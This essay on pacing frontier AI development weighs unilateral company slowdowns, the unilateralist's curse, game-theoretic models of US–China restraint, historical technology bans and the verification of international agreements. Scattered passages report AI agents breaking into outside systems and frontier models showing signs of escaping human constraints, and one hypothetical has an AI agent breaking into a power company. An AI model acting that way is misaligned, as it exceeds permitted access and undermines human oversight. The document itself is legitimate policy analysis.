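Larsen and Dean's wording is also ambiguous. They define capabilities work as research with "any" positive effect on capabilities, but elsewhere describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects. An interpretability study with a small chance of improving a future model could count as either. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use the non-capabilities share to make large capability gains. This is a sensible standard, but an auditor would need to recognise those gains before they happen. IFP, a Washington think tank, has a similar problem with its pacing proposal, which requires someone to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks.

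An earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Dean work, tries to avoid the classification. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, such as 25 per cent, on "transparent" safety work. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results, with limited exceptions, and would not have to decide whether a job was really about safety. A company would have little reason to put valuable capabilities research into this share, because its rivals could read it, and outsiders could spot obvious abuse. The proposal would also reserve another 70 per cent for serving customers, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else.

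Publication removes the private advantage a company gets from spillover, but the spillover still happens. If a safety team discovered a more efficient model design, the publication rule would give it to every developer in the world. Hobbhahn and Chan wanted researchers to avoid this by showing sensitive findings to a small group first. A company could also meet the rule by publishing harmless but useless experiments. Exceptions could keep dangerous findings private, but auditors would then have to judge what each finding could be used for, and companies would have a reason to exaggerate the danger of anything they wanted to keep secret.

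## What one actor can achieve alone

An actor without partners can usually widen the arrival gap more easily by speeding up a defence than by slowing the danger. A foundation that pays for air filters in a school gets cleaner air for the pupils whatever other donors decide. But if a company stops training AI models while four rivals keep working towards the same hazardous capability, the danger may arrive almost as early as before.

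### Why one funder can be enough

The reason is the unilateralist's curse and its reverse. In their 2016 paper on the curse, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg assumed that every actor wants the common good but can only roughly estimate a project's value. Suppose a new AI model would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale, and each of five developers estimates this value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each developer then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the model would do good. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 per cent. The one that goes ahead has made the most optimistic error and need not be less scrupulous than the others.

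Now suppose five funders are considering a defence with a true value of +1. Each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, but the defence goes unfunded only if all five reject it, and the probability of that is about 1 in 10,000.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also discuss projects that any one member of a group can spoil. A slowdown is often such a project. If five developers each have an 84 per cent chance of recognising that a slowdown is worthwhile, all five will join only 42 per cent of the time. With ten developers, the figure falls to 18 per cent.

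Real decisions are less independent than these. Developers read the same research and watch one another, so they may all make the same mistake or change their minds together. The curse also affects funders. If five of them consider a supposed defence that would really help attackers, there is the same 58 per cent chance that at least one will mistakenly back it. A funder who is alone in liking a project should ask whether the others rejected it, which would be evidence against it, or simply never looked at it.

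One funder's money is also not enough when a defence needs many people to adopt it. For example, getting every developer to use an alignment method can be as hard as getting them all to slow down.

### Burning a lead or dropping out of the race

A developer that slows down alone can still gain some time, depending on its position. If it is far enough ahead, it can spend extra time on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If it slows or stops even though others will overtake it, it is "dropping out of the race".

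Suppose that the leader would reach a hazardous capability *g* months before its closest rival, and that it slows by *s* months while everyone else carries on. The capability then first appears later by

min(*s*, *g*) months.

If the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, slowing down by two months delays dangerous AI by two months. Slowing down by a year delays it by only three months, because the rival gets there first. Slowing down does not delay the first arrival if the developer is in second place, so that developer can usually do more good by putting the same staff and computing power into protective work.

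This formula assumes that developers work separately. The earlier example, in which a developer responsible for a quarter of all progress could delay the hazard by eight months, assumed that they contribute to a common pool. The truth is probably in between, since companies keep many methods secret but also learn from one another.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why a developer might drop out anyway. It may refuse to risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will take the same risk. It may want to reduce the pressure on others to race, or to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. It can also keep publishing safety research, with more resources to do so. Restraint by a single company also doesn't require a powerful central body to enforce it.

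### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

One test case is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if necessary.

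Anthropic also began a trial waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff are moving from the teams that push the frontier to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved in the preceding months. Anthropic continues to sell its existing products.

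A developer that pauses alone uses up some of its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. At METR's reported doubling time, six weeks of progress would lengthen a model's time horizon by about 30 per cent, so a rival that continued at full speed could gain noticeably.

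The effect on the hazard is much smaller. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The postponement would be longer if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress. Gould and Bostock used the group's latest model to estimate how long the same wait would delay superintelligence (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The table compares their estimates with Larsen and Dean's estimate for an industry-wide compute cap.

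| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
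| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock point out that even the longer waits Amodei wants the law to require would be much shorter than the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September.

### Where the estimates come from

The AI Futures model simulates a feedback loop. Researchers and AI systems use computing power to run experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then does more of the next round of research. Progress also depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results, and the forecasters assume AI's research taste improves quickly. Since nobody knows the right values for these quantities, they use wide ranges and report the median result.

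Delaying one pretraining run barely slows this loop. Researchers continue their smaller experiments with the models they already have, and when training starts in January, it can use what they have learned since November. Rojas cites a footnote in which Amodei expects the smaller experiments to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The AI Futures estimate implies that they make up for more than 90 per cent of it. The two statements may be compatible, since Amodei seems to mean the date of Anthropic's next model and Lifland the later arrival of dangerous capabilities.

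A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows the research that leads to the next one. Research continues during the wait, though, because the company can use its previous model, and the closer that model is to the new one, the less the wait achieves. In a rough calculation, Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed six more generations of models before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and no progress during each 14-day wait. That gives a total delay of 84 days, which he considered generous to Anthropic. If research with the old model instead goes half as fast as with the new one, each wait delays research by only seven days and the total is 42.

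Gould and Bostock's figure is larger than Lifland's mainly because superintelligence is a later milestone, so the effects of more waits have added up by then. The two estimates roughly agree on the size of the delay, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other.

The dates in that modelling depend heavily on its assumptions. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong contributor ronbodkin (2026), presents a variant that separates two parts of research taste: telling which small-scale results will still hold in a large model, and telling whether a better test score reflects a real improvement. The second is harder to learn because feedback is slow and easy to misread. The variant's date for AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything is June 2027 if AI gains both abilities at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, and February 2029 if it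 gains the second at a sixth of that rate.

This assumption shifts the date by 20 months, far more than any measure Anthropic has adopted. The estimated delays may be more reliable than the dates, because some errors affect the forecasts with and without a measure equally. But if AI contributes less to research than the forecasters expect, keeping a new model out of research for two weeks will cause a shorter delay than they estimate.

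The model assumes that computing power grows by about 180 per cent a year, however fast AI improves. This is reasonable over a year or two unless the market crashes, but the estimates therefore leave out any change in investment that a slowdown causes. For example, if investors moved their money from a cautious company to a faster rival, the hazard might not arrive any later.

A delay in days is also a poor measure of some of what Anthropic did. The company wanted to improve security and alignment before training a more powerful model, and it gained the full six weeks to do so. The estimate of two to three days does not include the work of the 100 staff who changed jobs. If they make the next model much harder to steal or misuse, they will have widened the arrival gap mostly by getting protections ready sooner.

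### When followers depend on the leader

The formula for burning a lead assumes that a rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader, but rivals often use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal.

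Suppose the leader is *g* months ahead of its closest follower, and a fraction *f* of any delay to the leader also delays the follower. The leader can then slow by up to *g*/(1 − *f*) months without being overtaken. With a six-month lead, that is six months if none of the delay passes to the follower, and twelve if half of it does.

Nobody has measured this fraction, and it may be falling. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could drop up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation. A crackdown lengthens the leader's lead but also makes followers less dependent on the leader's models. If the lead grew from six months to nine while *f* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the leader could slow by only ten months instead of twelve. The leading American companies probably depend less on one another, since each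 can train a frontier model without copying another's.

Theft could remove a lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's research lead of a few months is illusory if China can steal the models or copy the methods behind them. Moving staff to security therefore helps a company preserve a lead that it may later want to use to proceed more cautiously.

Parrack thinks the United States' roughly nine-to-one advantage in computing power for AI is a better reason for confidence. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' models are equally good, as the square-root rule from Gan's scenario predicts. By the same rule, the company could move about 70 per cent of its research computing power to safety and security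 and still match the Chinese company's speed.

A national advantage mainly helps a government that slows all its companies at once. It does little for Anthropic, whose closest rivals have access to the same American chips. The advantage would also be less useful if China pooled its computing power in a single project while American companies kept dividing theirs.

Slowing down may hurt a company less than it seems. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, some of them after its agents broke into outside systems, have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. A company that avoided such setbacks by working more carefully might lose no time overall. Anthropic's shares were also up about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors think, though,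 and the price had fallen below its flotation level only the week before.

### The Race to the Top

Anthropic's case for building frontier AI depends on its influence over other developers. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its practices attract employees and customers that rivals also want. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

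The main evidence that one company can bring about wider change by acting first is Amodei's own account. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. This is consistent with Anthropic having influenced the accord, but the accord might have included those steps anyway.

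Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy, because the leading company has the most influence but being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that the strategy still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to lead. He thinks that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the practices it offers as a model are still badly inadequate.

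The disagreement depends partly on how much a careful company influences its rivals, as a rough calculation shows. In one example, Carlsmith supposes that the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if its competitor does. If the same figures apply to a careful company and its rivals, and the company has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, staying in the race lowers the total risk from 60 to about 56.7 per cent. If the company's example also reduces the risk from a rival finishing first to 55 per cent, the total falls to about 53.3 per cent. Taking part then lowers the risk by about 6.7 percentage points, half of it through influence on rivals.

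But by speeding up the field, the company also leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by roughly three percentage points, so speeding up the field by little more than two months would cancel the benefit of leading. At McAleese's guess of one point a year, it would take a speedup of almost seven years. Estimates of how much a single product can speed up the field also vary widely. For ChatGPT, Christiano estimated one to four weeks and Habryka 8 to 16 weeks. Gan's and Habryka's figures together give reason to doubt that leading the race is worthwhile, but the lost research time is much less of a concern if McAleese's guess is right.

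### Setting an example

A small voluntary step may matter more for its influence on others than for the time it gains directly. If Anthropic's example raised the chance of Larsen and Dean's compute cap by one percentage point, the expected delay would be a hundredth of a year, or 3.7 days, which is longer than the modelled delay from the six-week postponement.

The effect could also go the other way, with politicians concluding that companies were already pacing themselves and that no law was needed. The Race to the Top makes companies want to look responsible, and a token gesture can sometimes achieve that as well as a real sacrifice.

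An example is more persuasive if outsiders can check it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public. Outside evaluators who can see the company's plans would be a more dependable check, since a whistleblower has to take a personal risk.

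A company that acts alone is more certain to gain practice than to set an example that others follow. Lifland values the 14-day trial partly because it lets Anthropic rehearse a waiting period. Staff will have to decide which uses of a new model count as capabilities research, and whether safety teams may use the model during the wait. If governments later require longer waits, some of the loopholes will already be known.

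### Whether to stop or leave

Häggström thinks all this is far too little. He compares frontier AI to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour hardly helps and the driver should stop the car. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever competitors do. Anthropic will not adopt the longer waits without its rivals, and he regards this as a moral failure.

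The principle is hard to reject when stopping would prevent the disaster. But several companies are developing AI, and if one stops, the time gained is at most its lead over the others. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic on these grounds, arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if a company has about an 80 per cent chance of developing AI safely and its rivals only 60 per cent. The weakness of this defence is that every developer can believe it is the safest, though at most one of them can be right.

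Häggström answers that a company which stops should also raise awareness, so that its rivals come under pressure to stop too. This position is known as SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), and Alexander criticised it in an essay. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied with a version that is easier to defend. In this version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its capabilities research, or at least its large training runs. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is far quicker than negotiating a common definition, and moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. The company resumes if no others follow.

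This limits what the company can lose. If it has a three-month lead and resumes within three months, it may still be level with its closest rival, and the world has gained up to three months. If others do join, the gain could be much larger. But it is hard to tell whether they have joined, because a rival might announce a pause while continuing in secret, or slow down for reasons of its own. Irving observes that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence. He makes this point against those who think it simpler for companies to promise to pause if others do, but it applies equally to his own rule for resuming. A fixed end date would be easier to follow, but it would put less pressure on rivals, who could wait for it.

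Individual employees face a similar choice. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. An engineer who works on capabilities slows the company by leaving, but only until it finds a replacement. A safety researcher who leaves can do work that every developer may use and can criticise the industry freely, but may lose access to the newest models and any say in how the company uses them.

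Departures also affect Amodei's Race to the Top strategy, which works because companies compete for people who care about safety. If all those people refused to work for any frontier company, the companies would have no reason to compete for them unless better practices could win them back. Staff who leave therefore keep some of this influence only if they say publicly what would make them return. The most worried employees are also the most likely to leave, and a company that loses them will have fewer people to argue for the next delay or to report that the last one was a sham.

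## What agreement between rivals would take

A country that slows AI development alone can delay dangerous AI by no more than its lead over its closest rival, and the same is true of a company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A longer delay requires the rival to slow down too, which it will do only if it expects to gain more from holding back than from racing.

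### When holding back is the better choice

In Carlsmith's example, each of two countries puts the risk of extinction at 50 per cent if it alone rushes to build superintelligence. Each trusts its rival's safety work less than its own, so it puts the risk at 60 per cent if only the rival rushes. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 per cent.

The best choice also depends on who would lead the world if humanity survived. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a world led by one's own country has a value of 1, and a world led by the rival has a value of *v*. Suppose also that if neither country rushes, a surviving world is worth the average of 1 and *v*, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Each payoff in the table is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the world that follows.

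| Own country | Rival | Payoff if *v* = 0.5 | Payoff if *v* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Rushes | Holds back | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Holds back | Rushes | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 0.35 | 0.25 |

When *v* is 0.5, a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to rush if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but may each be tempted to leave for a hare. When *v* is 0, a country thinks a world led by its rival is no better than extinction, and it does better to rush whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides rush and get 0.25 each, when they would each get 0.45 if both held back. On these assumptions, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *v* is below one ninth and a stag hunt if it is above.

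In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own, so an agreement has to punish cheating. In a stag hunt, each side only needs to be confident enough that the other will keep its promise. When *v* is 0.5, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 46 per cent chance that its rival will too. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling here, because a government that expects its rival to race has a reason to race, which gives the rival the same reason.

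The incentives would be better still if two rushed projects failed independently and either failure caused extinction. The risk if both rushed would then be 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80 per cent. With *v* at 0.5, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival rushed.

Mistaken beliefs about the risk can make these incentives irrelevant. A government might think that AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction at any speed and that it has a two-in-three chance of winning the race. With *v* at 0.5, it would value the race at about 0.83 and mutual restraint at about 0.74, so it would refuse an agreement even if nobody could cheat. If the other government understands this, its best response is to race too, however worried it is.

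The two governments' beliefs therefore matter as much as any inspection system. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control when he met Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Trump was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

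In November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Because the journal is mainly for Party members, the essay is probably more than a message to foreign negotiators. But it doesn't commit China to anything, and a country that is behind in the AI race has its own reasons to stress the dangers of racing.

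### Which bans have held

Sandberg's history of attempts to hold back technology shows that agreement is possible, but mostly in easier cases than AI. The table gives rough ratings for some of his examples and for AI on his three conditions for a successful ban.

| Technology | Large, visible equipment? | Few people want it? | One point of decision? | Has the restriction held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
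| Blinding laser weapons | No | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Human reproductive cloning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weather weapons | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Strong encryption | No | No | No | No |
| Recreational drugs | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | No | Within a country, but not between countries | Not yet tried |

Most of the successes involved things that few people wanted. A 1977 convention prohibits changing the weather for military purposes if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Cloud seeding during the Vietnam War had been limited and unreliable, and nobody has yet made weather control useful to an army, so states gave up little by signing. The Red Cross praised the ban on blinding lasers, saying that no weapon had been banned before its use in battle since exploding bullets in 1868. But militaries have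 partly got round the ban by developing lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment.

A ban can fail when demand is strong and production is easy to hide. Decades of enforcement have sharply reduced scientific research on recreational drugs, but the drugs are still widely available, and criminals have kept inventing new products and ways to smuggle them. Sandberg concludes that bans affect research and business more than the technology itself, because researchers and companies usually work openly and want to obey the law. A poorly enforced AI ban could similarly stop careful developers while secret projects continued.

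Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison with AI, since many governments have wanted them. Governments couldn't keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict materials, processes and key components. Sandberg thinks political pressure has done more than law to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States used a similar bottleneck in 2006, when it stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Some people still got round the law, but it prevented a large market from growing.

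AI has a bottleneck too. About 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Frontier training also needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so governments can find the main sites. But code is as easy to copy as encryption software, and algorithms keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10 per cent of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1 per cent in about four and a half.

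The condition on demand is the hardest for AI to meet, because companies, armies and ordinary users all want better models. Nobody wants a superintelligence that escapes control, so a ban limited to systems likely to escape would face less resistance. But people disagree about which systems are likely to escape.

No authority can decide for every company in the world the way a national government can for those on its territory. The United States and China together come closest, because most frontier developers are in one or the other. They would also need the cooperation of the few other places that make advanced chips and the machines that print them.

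### A halt or a shared pace

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead an executive council, which other powerful states could join. Members would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models.

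To enforce these limits, member states would find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly two years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster would not be an immediate threat.

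Better algorithms would gradually make these limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year. After about four years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations at the start. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone gave about two years' worth of progress. The draft therefore also bans research towards more capable general AI, while allowing specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would have to monitor thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills, relying on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

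Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for this agreement, and suggest starting with transparency measures. In November 2025, they believed the full agreement would work if governments adopted it then, but warned that technical progress could weaken it. After another year of fast progress, governments would have to check whether the same limits were still low enough.

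The AI Futures Project published a different proposal in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a scenario in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Development continues, but both countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the countries would take three steps:

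1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They find the existing chips, using sales records and the size and power use of data centres.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect.

In the scenario, China agrees mainly because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. It also shares American fears about social disruption and loss of control. The United States agrees because it can't slow down safely while China continues. This is plausible, but it depends on China believing that it is behind and will stay behind.

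Lifland describes how the AI Futures Project would try to get such a deal. The United States would first pause AI research and development, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would turn to "Plan B" only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Under that plan, it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

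Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would probably require an international agreement, because doing so would take many years and the American lead is much shorter. He reads Amodei as believing that domestic measures could be enough. They disagree largely about how hard the safety problem is. If one extra year of research would solve it, the American lead might be long enough, but no country has a ten-year lead.

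Negotiations could also take too long. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons, followed nine years of intermittent talks. If Plan A is right that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, talks that took as long would finish about five years too late.

### Slowing a rival without its consent

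Countries can also restrain one another by threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the world through AI. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Fear of this response would discourage each state from trying. Such deterrence needs no treaty, and states would use spies to monitor one another's progress.

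Carlsmith sees some value in the idea because it builds on existing rivalries, but he thinks it looks dangerously unstable. It would fail, for example, if a country learned to protect its projects from sabotage. It also requires each side to recognise when the other is close to success. Satellites can spot data centres but not better algorithms, so a state might attack too late or start a war over a false alarm.

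Plan A uses the same threat to support an agreement. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes its "mutually assured compute destruction" as a version of the Hendrycks proposal. As Carlsmith describes it, countries would deliberately build approved data centres where the other side could destroy them if the deal collapsed. A government that expelled the inspectors would then risk losing its chips before it could use them to win. The threat would work as a deterrent only if the other side were willing to strike and the target could not defend itself.

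Export controls are a less violent way to slow a rival. Since October 2022, the American government has required licences for selling many advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, though it has changed the terms several times. These rules bind the sellers but do not require American AI companies to slow down. Officials enforce them by reviewing licence applications, checking shipments at customs and prosecuting smugglers.

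Export controls lengthen the leader's lead by slowing the follower, so they help to put defences first only if the leader uses that lead to slow down. They may also push China to build its own chip industry, which would make a future agreement harder to verify. IFP recommends that the US Commerce Department track where American chips are sold. These records would help to enforce the present controls and could help inspectors find chips under an agreement.

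### What governments and companies have agreed so far

At the Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement was light on details. Before a further meeting planned for Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover ways of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

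Days after the summit, six American companies signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies are Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and the White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

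Two wider initiatives followed in November. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

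| Measure | What it asks participants to do | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel and talks | Report AI incidents to each other and discuss risks | Few details are public |
| White House Accord | Maintain internal controls, audits and board oversight | Outside audits, with no legal force |
| Paris Call | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines or common risk limits |
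| UN Secretary-General's appeal | Develop a global framework within a year | The framework would include independent oversight |

None of these measures requires anyone to slow AI. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. IFP wants the American government to use the talks to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. That would be a useful next step even for a government that hasn't decided whether to slow down, because the equipment inspectors need has to be built before they can verify an agreement.

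### Catching a rival that cheats

A signatory could cheat by misusing a data centre that inspectors know about, by hiding chips, or by secretly improving its algorithms. Misuse of a known data centre is probably the easiest to detect. Inspectors could attach devices to the network cables to record the data entering and leaving the chips. They would then repeat a random sample of the declared work on their own computers and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the jobs were false and inspectors repeated 100 jobs, they would have a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one false job, provided that the records were complete and every false job failed the comparison.

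Such equipment is still experimental. Amodo, a hardware company with a commercial interest in the idea, is building a pilot system for a rack of Nvidia chips, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed*. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including the failures. Astral Codex Ten says the technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. A government that wants the option of a deal in 2028 therefore has to pay for this work now.

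Hidden chips are harder to deal with. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. At the rate of algorithmic progress Carlsmith cites, 1.5 per cent of the original computing power would match a paused frontier after only about four years. The four-year figure is for matching today's models, not for winning a race to superintelligence, and algorithms would improve more slowly with so few chips for experiments. Still, the gap between the estimates shows that how long an agreement stays safe depends heavily on research that is hard to observe.

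Secret research is the hardest kind of cheating to rule out. The convention banning biological weapons had no effective inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing it. Carlsmith doubts that countries could verify a decades-long ban on algorithmic research, but he thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world.

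An agreement can survive some uncertainty. In the stag hunt with *v* at 0.5, each side needs to be only 46 per cent confident that the other is holding back, though a real government would surely want more. Several imperfect methods can together provide this confidence. If chip records, inspections and whistleblowers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, it would escape all three only one time in eight.

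An agreement that lets development continue safely would also need a regulator that can see developers' secret methods. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's methods, approve its next model and keep its secrets from competitors. An international regulator would employ people from rival countries, and each country would expect its secrets to leak. Leaks would also help secret projects advance. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle to any agreement that allows some development instead of stopping everyone.

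Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that both countries would accept this loss of secrecy under Plan A. Each would see the other's AI research, so both could learn which methods looked dangerous and avoid them. But the leading country would give up a military and commercial advantage that it couldn't recover if the deal collapsed. A complete halt, as in the MIRI draft, requires less sharing but leaves no easy way to approve a safer model.

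### Countries that refuse to join

A deal between the United States and China would not restrain anyone else. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. They propose withholding chips from countries that refuse to join, then imposing sanctions, and as a last resort disrupting those countries' projects. Plan A also offers rewards, including access to advanced models, data centres on a country's own territory and a share of the wealth from AI.

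These measures should work against most countries as long as training needs thousands of specialised chips, but they would become much less reliable if a small hidden cluster were enough. Any threat of force is also dangerous, because an attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centre could start a war worse than the capability it was meant to prevent. A coalition may therefore have to accept delaying some countries rather than stopping them.

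### Concentration of power

An organisation strong enough to restrain every AI developer could also abuse that strength. National regulators usually avoid this problem. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Carlsmith fears that this separation would be lost between countries, because there is no neutral body to certify AI. The states that decide who may build powerful AI might also be the only ones that have it.

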